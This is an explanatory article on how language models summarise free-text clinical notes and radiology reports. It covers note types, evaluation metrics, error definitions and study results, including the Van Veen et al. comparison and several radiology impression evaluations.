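# Summarising free-text clinical notes with language models, and why it is harder than summarising standardised reports

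## Clinical notes, standardised reports and what a summary must do

Clinical summarisation means condensing what clinicians have written about a patient into a shorter text that another reader can act on. The source text may be a single scan report of a hundred words or a chart that has grown for twenty years. Hospitals now use large language models to summarise both, but much of the early evidence that the models do this well came from short documents, particularly radiology reports. A model that summarises those reports well can still leave out of a chart summary a fact that the next doctor needed, even when the summary reads smoothly and nearly everything in it is true.

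Tian, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models*, treated summarising clinical notes and summarising standardised reports as separate tasks. A radiology summary gives the result of one imaging study. A summary of clinical notes has to convey the patient's overall status, progress and plan, drawing on many observations, examinations and conversations. This difference in purpose partly explains why clinical notes are harder to summarise, and much of the remaining difficulty comes from the documents themselves.

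### What a record holds

The electronic health record (EHR) is the software that holds a patient's notes, test results, orders and reports. A clinical note is free text that a doctor, nurse or other clinician writes about a patient. A standardised report has a fixed purpose and fixed sections, and usually one author who describes one event.

| Document | Usual writer | Reader and purpose |
|---|---|---|
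| Admission note ("history and physical") | Admitting doctor or nurse practitioner | The ward team: reason for admission, history, examination, probable diagnosis, first plan |
| Progress note | Ward doctors, usually daily; also nurses and therapists | Colleagues and the next shift: what has changed since the last note |
| Consult note | A specialist | The team that asked for an opinion |
| Nursing note | Nurses, often several times a day | The next shift and the doctors: symptoms, care given |
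| Emergency note | Emergency clinician | Whoever takes over: complaint, tests, treatment, where the patient went |
| Discharge summary | Hospital doctor | The next clinician: the whole stay and what should follow |
| Radiology report | One radiologist | The doctor who ordered the scan: detailed findings, then a short conclusion, the impression |
| Templated forms | Nurses, or software connected to monitors | Anyone who needs a value: vital signs, scores, checklists in fixed fields |

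Who writes which notes varies from hospital to hospital. At the two teaching hospitals in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, residents and senior ward doctors write most of the daily progress notes, in a template that automatically pulls in medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results. In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, nurse practitioners at a hospital in southern Taiwan wrote all 70 admission notes. HL7's *Consolidated CDA (C-CDA)*, a standard for exchanging clinical documents, cites dictionary definitions of "progress note" that cover notes by doctors, nurses, therapists and social workers.

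Readers also use the record differently. In *Data Representation Structure to Support Clinical Decision-Making*, Yakob, Laliberté and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit in Montreal about which parts of the record they open. Every group opened the consultants' notes more than three times a shift and the admission note once at most. Doctors opened the daily progress notes two or three times a shift and nurses once at most, and readers often relied on the conclusion alone. Different readers therefore need different summaries of the same chart. Salience is the usual word for how strongly a fact deserves a place in a summary, given a reader and a purpose. A model has to judge salience whether or not anyone has told it who will read the summary.

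A note's purpose also shapes its content. According to a systematic review, *Sepsis prediction, early detection, and identification using clinical text for machine learning*, a note may serve as an order, a plan, a log of events, a message to the next shift, or a document that the law or the administration requires. A treating doctor may have no use for text written to meet legal or administrative requirements, but it sits in the chart with everything else.

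### Heterogeneous, sparse and unstructured

Many people write clinical notes, in different styles, with different abbreviations and for different purposes. Mashima, Tanigawa and Yokoi (2024), in *Information heterogeneity between progress notes by physicians and nurses*, compared doctors' and nurses' notes for 83 patients on a Japanese gastroenterology ward. Over 806 patient-days, 74 doctors wrote 1,415 progress notes and 68 nurses wrote 3,456. Software that recognises medical terms found a digestive disease in the doctors' notes on 68.4% of days and in the nurses' notes on 30.9%. For the group of diseases that includes diabetes, the figures were 41.7% and 2.9%. Nurses recorded symptoms on more days than doctors did (75.2% against 68.5%), and recorded symptoms of mood, perception and behaviour on more than twice as many days. A model given only the doctors' notes will miss some of what the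 nurses recorded.

Doctors write different notes even about the same patient. In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) asked 35 psychiatrists and 24 internists to write a first consultation note on each of the same two invented cases. In one excerpt about the depressed patient, a psychiatrist recorded a referral by an occupational physician and mild suicidal thoughts without a specific plan. An internist put "suicidal ideation" at the end of a list that began with insomnia. Both notes are accurate, but a summary of the internist's note cannot show how serious the risk was.

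Abbreviations add to the difficulty, though they are probably not the largest part of it. Kugic, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*, give the example of "RA", which can mean rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air. Clinicians in a hurry seldom write out the long form, and the meaning can change between specialties and hospitals. But in *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts*, about 81% of the short forms in a test corpus had a single or clearly dominant meaning, and the other 19% were moderately to highly ambiguous.

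The facts that matter to a given reader are also spread thinly across a long chart. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at the emergency departments of one US health system. The median was 5 notes and 1,735 words in 2006. In 2022 it was 359 notes and 58,662 words, not counting radiology and laboratory reports, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby-Dick*. A 400-word summary of the median 2022 chart would have a compression ratio (source length divided by summary length) of about 147. Some of this text is repeated because clinicians copy earlier notes forward, but a model still has to find the new information among the copied text.

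Clinical notes can be sparse in this sense and still be full of medical content. *Exploring Named Entity Recognition Potential* (Kocaman, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared documents from 5,000 patients at Mount Sinai in New York. The average patient had 21 progress and care notes and 5 radiology documents. Clinical terms made up 22% of the text in the progress notes and 17% in the radiology documents. Progress notes averaged eight clinical terms a sentence and radiology documents averaged two, but the median was two for both, so the gap comes from a minority of very crowded sentences. A model summarising a chart has too many facts to choose from, and most of them have little bearing on the current question.

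A single note can also be sparse because its writer leaves out what a colleague would know. Taira, Garlid and Speier (2023), in *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework*, contrast the complete sentences of radiology reports with the fragments common in doctors' notes. They quote a note with "no tobacco" and, a few words later, "smoked 3 packs per day x 17 years". The reader has to infer that the patient stopped after 51 pack-years (packs a day multiplied by years), and the note doesn't give the date they quit. A summary that kept only "no tobacco" would omit a smoking history directly relevant to lung cancer screening. Radiologists also leave things out. In a chest X-ray report, "left apex" means the apex of the left lung's upper lobe. Taira and colleagues argue that such brevity works because writer and reader share expectations about what a report will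 cover. A reader from another specialty may not share them, and a model may not either.

In unstructured text, no fixed field shows where to find a fact. A form has a box for smoking status, but in a chart it may be in the admission note, a nurse's note or a consultant's passing comment, or in all of them with different values. Yakob and colleagues reproduce three progress notes on breathing problems from their intensive care unit. One starts with a steroid dose and the removal of a breathing tube, another with the oxygen flow rate. The third lists three drugs before the ventilator settings and ends with "7.4/34/20.8", an unlabelled string that a clinician will recognise as a blood gas result. Templates that import laboratory values give a note some visible order, but clinicians still write their reasoning as free text.

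### Kinds of summary

An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new sentences. When asked for a summary, a large language model normally writes an abstractive one. Extraction makes invention nearly impossible, though it can still mislead, as the "no tobacco" fragment would. Abstraction can combine facts from distant notes into one statement, but it can introduce errors in doing so.

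Single-document summarisation works from one text, as when a model writes the impression of a radiology report from its findings. In multi-document summarisation, the model must merge repeated information from many texts, put events in order, and decide which version to use when two notes disagree. An extractive method can copy both contradictory statements and leave the reader to resolve them, whereas an abstractive method has to resolve the contradiction or describe it.

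### How researchers score a summary

The easiest scores to compute compare a model's summary with a reference summary that a clinician wrote. ROUGE and BLEU measure overlap in words and short phrases. ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can count as a match.

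An invented example shows the weakness of word overlap. Suppose the reference is "moderate aortic stenosis, repeat echo in six months", meaning a narrowed heart valve and a follow-up ultrasound. A summary that replaces "moderate" with "severe" keeps seven of the eight words in order, for a ROUGE-L recall of 0.875. "Echocardiogram again in half a year for moderate AS" is correct but keeps only one of the eight words in order, for a recall of 0.125. BERTScore would score the paraphrase higher, but it could still give the summary with the wrong severity a high mark, because that summary otherwise matches the reference. Tian and colleagues report that automatic scores of both kinds often correlate weakly with human judgement.

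Concept-overlap scores are meant to fix this. Software finds the medical concepts in the summary and the reference and maps them to a standard vocabulary, so that "heart attack" matches "myocardial infarction". Precision is the share of the summary's concepts that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's concepts that also appear in the summary. Both depend on the software's accuracy. When a clinician checked 342 sentences for Kocaman and colleagues, their model had correctly judged whether a condition was present or absent in 89% of them. A score that confuses "chest pain" with "no chest pain" can reward a dangerous summary. Reference-based scores also don't penalise a summary for leaving out a fact that the clinician left out of the reference.

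Clinicians can instead rate summaries directly for accuracy, completeness or usefulness. In a blinded rating they do not know whether a model or a colleague wrote the text, so their opinion of AI does not affect the score. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement between two raters exceeds chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Mashima and colleagues used it to compare their software with a gastroenterologist's reading of 106 patient-days. The software and the gastroenterologist each found symptoms in the doctors' notes on about three-quarters of the days, so they would have agreed on about 63% of days by chance. The kappa of 0.61 corresponds to agreement on about 86% of days.

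Error counts are the most informative measure for a clinician, but they depend heavily on how errors are defined. An omission is clinically important information that is in the source but missing from the summary. A hallucination is a statement that the source does not support. An inaccuracy is a fact from the source that the summary reports wrongly. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers marked an inaccuracy when a summary described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker, and a hallucination when a summary mentioned follow-up with rheumatology and neurology but the note contained neither.

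Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere:

- In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary that gave a patient's aortic stenosis as "severe" when it was "moderate" counts as a hallucination. The emergency reviewers would probably have called it an inaccuracy.
- In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found 11 errors in the AI-written texts and labelled one a hallucination. That summary gave worsening control as the reason for a higher dose of a diabetes drug, when the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one.
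- *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, lists "clinically consequential omission" as a type of hallucination.
- In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, the yardstick for both errors is a reference text and not the source, so a true fact that the reference lacks can count as a hallucination.

Error rates from two studies are comparable only if the definitions match, and often they do not.

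### Why an omission is harder to see

Omissions are harder to catch than hallucinations, because a doctor who doubts a statement about rheumatology can search the chart for it, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to doubt. A summary that drops a penicillin allergy looks the same as the summary of a patient who has no allergy, so a reviewer can notice the omission only by already knowing about the allergy or by going back to the chart. At 250 words a minute, the median emergency chart of 2022 would take nearly four hours to read. Patterson and colleagues estimate that an emergency doctor has about 20 minutes for everything to do with one patient.

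The asymmetry also affects measurement. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of model-written clinical notes in which Asgari and colleagues used 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The hallucination rate is fairly easy to interpret, because anyone can check each sentence of a summary against the source. An omission rate requires someone to decide beforehand which facts from the source the summary should include. Two careful clinicians can disagree about that, and a stricter list will raise the rate even if the summary stays the same. Software that looks for omissions also needs such a list, and researchers have only begun to test how often human reviewers notice a missing fact without one.

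## Radiology reports: turning one author's findings into an impression

Radiology reports come closest to supplying a ready-made list of the facts a summary should contain, because every finished report includes both the findings and an expert's summary of them, the impression. According to *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, the impression is often the only part the referring clinician reads closely, so a fact that appears only in the findings may never reach the person who would act on it.

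### From findings to impression

The format of a radiology report makes it much easier to summarise, as an invented chest X-ray report shows. The request gives the reason for the scan as three days of cough and fever, with possible pneumonia. The findings take 24 words: "Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe. Small right pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax. Old healed fracture of the left sixth rib." An opacity is a patch that looks whiter than healthy lung, an effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around it. The impression takes eight words: "Right lower lobe pneumonia with a small effusion."

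A model that has to write those eight words has an easy source to work from. One radiologist wrote all of it about one examination, so no two authors disagree and no later note overrides an earlier one. The fixed sections separate the observations from the conclusion. The reader is the doctor who asked about pneumonia, so the model can choose among the five findings by their relevance to that question. The opacity and the effusion are relevant, the normal heart and the absent pneumothorax are routine checks, and the rib fracture healed long ago. Only the last step, inferring pneumonia from the opacity, goes beyond the wording of the findings, and the fever in the request supports it.

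In other reports, the impression differs more from the findings. *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports* (Sun, Leong and Li, 2025) reproduces a brain MRI report on a 67-year-old man with suspected ischemia (tissue damage from a lack of blood). The findings describe patches of "restricted diffusion" in the right half of the brain. The impression calls them acute ischemia, mostly in the territory of the middle cerebral artery. The findings name neither the diagnosis nor the artery, so the radiologist supplied both from medical knowledge. The impression also leaves out two old strokes that the findings mention. That may have been sensible, since the question was about new damage, but a neurologist planning long-term treatment might have wanted them included.

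### Short texts and fixed vocabularies

Findings and impressions are short. The table gives their average lengths in tokens, the word pieces a model reads, for three English-language datasets that Van Veen and colleagues (2024) used to compare the same models across several types of document. Open-i contains chest X-ray reports from Indiana University. The two MIMIC datasets come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

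| Dataset | Findings (tokens) | Impression (tokens) | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-i, chest X-rays | 52 | 14 | 3.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 75 | 22 | 3.4 |
| MIMIC-III, CT and MRI | 160 | 61 | 2.6 |

These ratios are far below the 147 of the emergency chart example. At a ratio of three, a model seldom has to choose between two important facts. Some collections need more compression. Sun and colleagues found a mean ratio of 7.57 in a sample of 7,893 reports from the University of Chicago, although impressions of only a few words can raise such an average sharply. Whole reports are short in other countries too. Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* that the median report at a university hospital in Munich had 92 words for an X-ray and 177 for a CT scan.

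Some branches of radiology also standardise their vocabulary. Many breast radiologists use BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a set of terms maintained by the American College of Radiology. It defines how to describe a mass, such as by an oval or irregular shape and a circumscribed or indistinct margin. Each report ends with a numbered assessment category, such as 2 for a benign finding or 4 for a suspicious one that usually leads to a biopsy. Such a scale makes a summary easier to check, because there are only a few possible conclusions and software can flag a report that lacks a category.

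Choosing the right term still takes judgement. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) gives the example of a trainee's draft that described a 6-millimetre area in the right breast as a possible mass or a cluster of cysts "with indistinct margins". The senior radiologist's final version describes a benign oval cyst of the same size. Indistinct margins are a warning sign in BI-RADS, so the edit removed a reason for concern. GPT-4o, which checked the trainees' drafts for errors, disagreed with the senior radiologist about this case.

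### How available data steered the research

*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies that tested language models on clinical summarisation, found by searching five databases for work published between January 2019 and June 2024. Seventeen used radiology reports as their source. Writing the impression was the most common task (12 studies according to the review's results section, 15 according to its discussion), and only three studies attempted the hospital course of a discharge summary. Fifteen studies used MIMIC data and eight used the Indiana X-rays. Only two described a model that worked from several documents at once, though most of the 30 did not report how many documents their models received.

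Data availability explains much of this pattern. Researchers anywhere can apply to use MIMIC, while privacy rules restrict access to most hospitals' notes. Radiology reports also already contain reference summaries, so nobody has to pay clinicians to write them. Sun and colleagues used 957,134 reports from one medical centre and describe the pairing of findings with impressions as ideal for training. The reports' short length also suited older models. Twelve of the 30 studies used BERT-family models, which commonly read at most 512 tokens, enough for a typical findings section but far too few for a chart.

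Convenient data can shift a study's purpose. According to Bednarczyk and colleagues, Helwan and colleagues set out to simplify radiology reports for patients, but their models generated impressions, which radiologists write for other doctors.

Bednarczyk and colleagues ask whether clinical need or available data has driven the field, and they call the practical need for automated impressions debatable. Hospitals are buying the software, which is some evidence of need. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial systems that draft impressions are now in widespread use, though several of its authors work for Rad AI, which sells one. Demand for impressions does not make them a good test of how models handle other clinical text.

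The review also found little work on safety. Only one of the 30 studies, by Van Veen and colleagues, analysed the risk to patients. Six sorted their models' errors into types, and two tested a model on data from outside its training set. Ten relied on automatic scores alone. Human raters, where studies used them, usually saw 50 documents or fewer. Up to mid-2024, the evidence that language models summarise clinical text well came largely from short reports, and few researchers had checked even those for harmful omissions.

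### The Peking University evaluation

Models can do well on simple reports. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a test on 25 cases in which radiologists rated GPT-4's impressions about as highly as human ones and misjudged who had written them about 39% of the time. Longer and more varied reports were harder to summarise.

*Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the findings from 300 Chinese reports from Peking University Cancer Hospital, all on patients with suspected or confirmed lung cancer. The reports were split equally between chest CT, ultrasound of the neck and abdomen, and whole-body PET-CT, which combines CT with an image of how strongly tissues take up a radioactive tracer. Each prompt included zero, one or three examples of a finished report. The researchers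 ran eight of the models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, in January 2024 and the ninth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024, so these models are now several generations old.

Two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist rated the impressions written by the five commercial models from 1 to 5, without knowing which model or prompt had produced each one. The table shows the highest average rating that any model received with any prompt, so one column can include results from several models.

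| Rating (1 to 5) | Chest CT | Ultrasound | Whole-body PET-CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.80 | 4.51 | 4.31 |
| Correctness | 4.33 | 4.16 | 3.73 |
| Conciseness | 4.49 | 4.21 | 4.13 |
| Similarity to a radiologist's writing | 4.11 | 4.01 | 3.39 |
| Could replace the radiologist's impression | 3.54 | 3.71 | 2.99 |

The clinicians judged that the models could not replace radiologists in writing impressions, especially for PET-CT reports with long findings. Those reports, which cover the whole body, received the lowest scores for correctness and replaceability. Longer and more wide-ranging reports were thus harder to summarise, even within one specialty at one hospital.

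The high completeness scores need careful interpretation, because a model that repeats most of the findings will rarely miss anything. Without an example in the prompt, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen had the best completeness score for CT (4.80) and the worst conciseness score (1.41). Adding one example report to the prompt raised the conciseness of Baidu's ERNIE Bot from 2.46 to 4.49 and lowered its completeness only from 4.73 to 4.59, so much of the extra text had added little. Hu and colleagues also measured completeness against the radiologist's impression, not the findings, so a model would not lose completeness points for leaving out the two old strokes in the brain MRI report.

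The three raters differed widely. One rater's average score for replaceability was no higher than 2.97 for any type of impression, while another's was 4.56 for the best ultrasound impressions. Word overlap did not reliably predict the clinicians' ratings. When the prompt contained no example, Tongyi Qianwen's ultrasound impressions had a BLEU score of zero, mainly because they were far longer than the radiologists' impressions, yet the clinicians rated their completeness at 4.49.

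HuatuoGPT, a small open model, was tuned for medicine, but more than 40% of its PET-CT impressions were cut off or contained repeated text. Hu and colleagues also removed explanations and disclaimers from all the outputs by hand before scoring them, which a radiologist would have to do for each draft.

### Drafts from routine reporting

*Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions*, published by Khatami, Abbaspour-Raddakheli and colleagues in July 2026, came closer to daily practice. It used PET-CT reports that trainees at The Ottawa Hospital had drafted in routine work between September and December 2024, before a senior doctor revised them. The study compared 100 impressions written by the trainees with 100 that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the trainees' findings, the patient's history and the technical details of the scan. Three nuclear medicine physicians, all co-authors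 of the paper, rated the impressions without knowing who had written them.

| Rating | ChatGPT-4o | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Not complete | 3 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| No next step where the raters expected one | 14 of 81 | 26 of 64 |
| Possible harm to the patient's outcome | 3 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

The raters judged completeness by whether the impression omitted anything that could change the interpretation or treatment, such as a key lesion. By that measure, the model omitted less than the trainees did. Its lead in recommending next steps, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, probably overstates its advantage, because Khatami and colleagues had told it to suggest them. They also note that some referral notes already contained a plan, which a trainee might have seen no reason to repeat. The raters saw only the written report, so if a trainee had overlooked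 a lesion on the scan, neither the model's impression nor the ratings would reflect it.

In their comments, the physicians criticised the trainees mostly for inaccuracy. A third of the criticisms of ChatGPT-4o were about excessive length, a complaint nobody made about the trainees.

Phadke and colleagues measured that habit more closely. They compared three impressions for each of 200 reports on cancer patients' CT scans at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida: the radiologist's original, one by GPT-4.1 with a detailed prompt, and one by Rad AI's model, which the company had tuned on two to five years of each radiologist's reports. The originals averaged 41 words, the tuned model's impressions 34 and GPT-4.1's 75. The radiologists who wrote the reports gave GPT-4.1 the highest completeness score, 2.95 out of 3, against 2.87 for their own impressions and 2.74 for the tuned model's. But they gave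 it 1.30 for conciseness, against 2.75 for their own, and strongly preferred the other two versions.

The cancer doctors who receive such reports had no clear preference among the three and found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer. Extra detail may burden radiologists more than readers. But a general model avoids omissions here partly by including nearly everything, which works when the result is 75 words long. This approach is of little use on a long chart, where a readable summary has to leave out almost all of the text.

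These quality scores also vary between raters. Phadke and colleagues had pairs of raters score some of the same cases and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa. Among radiologists who had not written the reports, alpha was 0.67 for conciseness, 0.30 for completeness and 0.03 for correctness. When raters agree on correctness hardly more often than chance, a small difference between two average correctness scores is weak evidence of a real difference.

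Counts of specific errors are easier to interpret, and the clearest ones come from systems that draft a whole chest X-ray report from the image, which is a different task from summarising findings. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists checked original reports alongside reports generated by a system named MAIRA-X. They found no critical error in 97.0% of the originals and 95.4% of the generated reports, and at least one faulty sentence in 11.0% of the originals and 12.3% of the generated reports. They counted an omission when a whole sentence about a finding or a medical tube was missing, and found more than one omission in 0.8% of the originals and 1.3% of the generated reports.

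Physics World reported on a hospital where a model drafted reports for plain X-rays during normal work. Across 23,960 X-rays, the average time to write a report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds with the model's help. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 reports written with the model's help and 16 written without it. These counts include only the errors that somebody noticed, and they don't show how reliably radiologists notice a missing word.

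### How standardised is a standardised report?

Radiology reports are more regular than the rest of the record, but Puttkammer and colleagues point out that most are still narratives whose format and terms vary between institutions and radiologists. They used gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to sort free-text reports from the Munich hospital into 150 templates. The model's choice matched the experts' for 83.0% of reports about a single body region and 29.7% of reports that covered several.

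Writing styles also differ between radiologists, so Rad AI tuned its model on each radiologist's past reports. Such tuning teaches a model both a radiologist's style and what they tend to leave out. Hu and colleagues caution that their 300 reports came from one hospital with a fairly uniform style and that results could differ elsewhere.

The largest departure from the standard picture is that an impression can depend on information missing from the findings. *Chatbots in Radiology* explains that radiologists have to combine what they see on the scan with the patient's clinical information to write a useful impression. The Ottawa trainees could consult clinical notes, pathology reports and earlier scans.

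Earlier scans can change the correct impression. Suppose the patient with the cough had an X-ray six weeks ago that showed the same opacity in the same place. Pneumonia normally clears, so a radiologist who looks at both images would probably write "Persistent right lower lobe opacity, CT recommended to exclude a tumour". If the findings describe only the new image, their 24 words do not change. A model that reads only those words and the request will write "pneumonia" again, and a rater who checks its impression against the same text will find it correct and complete.

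## The same models on radiology reports, patient questions and progress notes

Separate studies cannot settle whether clinical notes are harder to summarise than radiology reports, because the studies also differ in their models, prompts and raters. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) removed most of those differences in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* by running the same eight models on four kinds of clinical text. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2024, and researchers still cite it as evidence that models can match doctors at summarising. For example, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* cites it when discussing summaries of knee rehabilitation guidance. However, the study covers only models available by the end of July 2023, and the strongest, GPT-4, could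 read 32,768 tokens at once.

### Four tasks and eight models

The study used six public datasets: the three radiology collections already described and one for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Source | Summary to write | Average tokens, source and summary | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | Findings | Impression | 52–160 and 14–61 | 2.6–3.7 |
| Patient questions | A message to the US National Library of Medicine | One short question | 83 and 14 | 5.9 |
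| Progress notes | One intensive care note | A list of problems | 1,013 and 23 | 44 |
| Conversations | Transcript of a visit to the doctor | Assessment and plan | 1,512 and 211 | 7.2 |

Van Veen and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a model for a task. The first, in-context examples, puts documents and their finished summaries in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. For each test document, the researchers chose the most similar documents from a training set as examples, doubling the number until the prompts became too long for the model. The second, light fine-tuning, uses the training pairs to adjust a small fraction of the model's weights, often less than 0.1%. The team could fine-tune only the open models this way, because OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

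They scored every combination on 250 test documents per dataset, or 100 for the conversations, using word overlap, BERTScore and a concept-overlap score called MEDCON. Even one example in the prompt improved scores considerably in almost all cases. Med-Alpaca, which its developers had tuned on medical questions and answers, summarised worse than Alpaca, the general model it came from. Prompt wording also affected the scores. On chest X-ray reports, GPT-3.5 had a ROUGE-L of 35.5 out of 100 when told it was a medical expert and 27.8 when told it was a wizard in Middle Earth.

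GPT-4, given as many examples as would fit in its prompt, was the best system overall. Its summaries were closest to the clinicians' on the Indiana chest X-rays (ROUGE-L 68.2) and furthest from them on the progress notes (27.2). Its summaries of the notes also had the lowest MEDCON score of the six datasets, 31.5, so GPT-4 and the clinicians often disagreed about which problems to list as well as how to word them.

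### From a progress note to a problem list

The progress notes come from ProbSum, a dataset that Gao, Dligach and colleagues (2023) describe in *Overview of the Problem List Summarization (ProbSum) 2023 Shared Task*. Doctors caring for intensive care patients in Boston wrote the notes in the four-part format that medical schools teach. The subjective section covers symptoms and history, and the objective section holds vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings. The assessment sums up the patient's condition in a sentence or two. The plan has a heading for each problem, followed by its treatment. Annotators marked the problem names in the plan and joined them into a list, which a model has to produce from the other three sections.

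One example from Gao and colleagues is a 72-year-old man with metastatic rectal cancer who came in with diarrhoea and then began to bleed from the gut. The list taken from his doctor's plan has six entries: the bleeding, the diarrhoea, ulcers from the oesophagus to the duodenum, acute renal failure, a blocked vein in the chest and the cancer. A model can find most of these in the other sections of the note. But the passages reproduced in the paper do not mention the kidneys, so a model would probably have to infer the renal failure from a laboratory value.

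Gao and colleagues say the task is hard because the notes carry old diagnoses that no longer matter, text written for billing, pasted tables of results and many abbreviations. Some problems in the plan appear nowhere else in the note, so the task is partly one of diagnosis. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* uses the same data to predict diagnoses. Eight teams entered a competition on ProbSum in 2023, and the best reached a ROUGE-L of 32.77. The organisers called the task "far from solved". None of the teams included or consulted a clinician.

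ProbSum is nonetheless among the more orderly collections of clinical notes. Gao and colleagues excluded nurses' and social workers' notes because these do not follow the four-part format. The remaining notes are written by doctors in fixed sections, so the dataset tests how well models handle long notes and select the relevant content more than how well they handle a variety of authors.

### What the physicians preferred

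Ten physicians then compared GPT-4's summaries with the clinicians'. Five radiologists judged the summaries of 100 radiology reports, and five hospital internists judged those of 100 patient questions and 100 progress notes. They saw each source with both summaries, unlabelled and in random order, and chose which captured more of the important information, which contained less false information and which contained less unimportant information. Van Veen and colleagues left out the conversations because the transcripts were too unwieldy to read in bulk, so the task with the longest sources had no human evaluation.

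Across all the responses, the physicians preferred the model's summary in 36% of cases, rated the two equal in 45% and preferred the clinician's in 19%. The table gives the average scores on a scale from −10 to 10, with positive scores favouring GPT-4.

| Question | Radiology reports | Patient questions | Progress notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Correctness | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 (not significant) |
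| Conciseness | 0.0 (not significant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

GPT-4's problem lists were about as long as the doctors' (29 tokens against 27), so length does not explain its lead on completeness. Its lead on correctness was smaller for the notes than for the radiology reports, and one of the five internists favoured the doctors on the notes. The physicians found GPT-4 more concise in every task except radiology. Van Veen and colleagues attribute this exception to the radiology prompt, which asked for "minimal text", whereas the other prompts set a limit of 15 words or of three to seven problems.

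The scores varied widely around their averages. For completeness on progress notes, the mean was 2.6 and the standard deviation was 6.9, so the internists often strongly preferred one list or the other. They also agreed with each other about this more than the radiologists did about impressions (an intraclass correlation of 0.77 against 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers also counted false information of three types.

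| Type of error | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an ambiguous passage | 6% | 9% |
| Changing a fact in the source | 2% | 4% |
| Inventing something the source does not support | 5% | 12% |

In one case a physician blamed the model for inventing a urinary tract infection that was actually in the doctor's list. But the comparison may be too hard on the doctors, who had seen the patients when they wrote their plans. The physicians in the study judged each list against the note without its plan, so some of what looked invented may have been true information that the rest of the note did not contain.

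Van Veen and colleagues took the 27 radiology reports and 44 progress notes for which physicians had found one summary more complete or more correct than the other, and asked what harm could result if a clinic used the worse summary. Over all the samples, the likelihood of possible harm was 14% for the clinicians' summaries and 12% for the model's, and the extent of possible harm was 22% and 16%, respectively. The calculation assumed no harm wherever the two summaries were about equally good, so a case counted as harmless if both left out the same important fact.

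### Heterogeneous text or a short context window?

Among the open models, FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2 did better than Llama-2 and Vicuna on radiology reports and worse on patient questions and progress notes. The FLAN models are sequence-to-sequence models, in which one part of the network encodes the whole input and another part writes the output. Llama-2 and Vicuna are autoregressive models, which, like GPT-4, continue a text one token at a time. Patient questions and progress notes vary more in wording and format than radiology reports, so Van Veen and colleagues hypothesise that autoregressive models gain an advantage as the text becomes more varied.

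Their measure of varied wording is rough. It divides the number of different words in a dataset by the total number of words, which gives 0.21 for the questions, 0.15 for the notes and 0.08 to 0.11 for the radiology reports. The ratio tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common words recur, and these datasets range from 126 to 128,000 documents. The dates and test results in the progress notes probably raise their ratio.

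A short context window could produce the same pattern on the notes. FLAN-T5's window held only 512 tokens, about half of an average note, so the whole note rarely fit. FLAN-UL2's held 2,048 tokens, enough for an average note but not for a worked example as well. By the same estimate, Llama-2 had room for one or two examples and GPT-4 for 16. Since a single example helped nearly every model, these differences alone could have changed the ranking. Vicuna had the same window as FLAN-UL2, so comparing those two models on the notes would test the hypothesis more fairly than comparing the two types.

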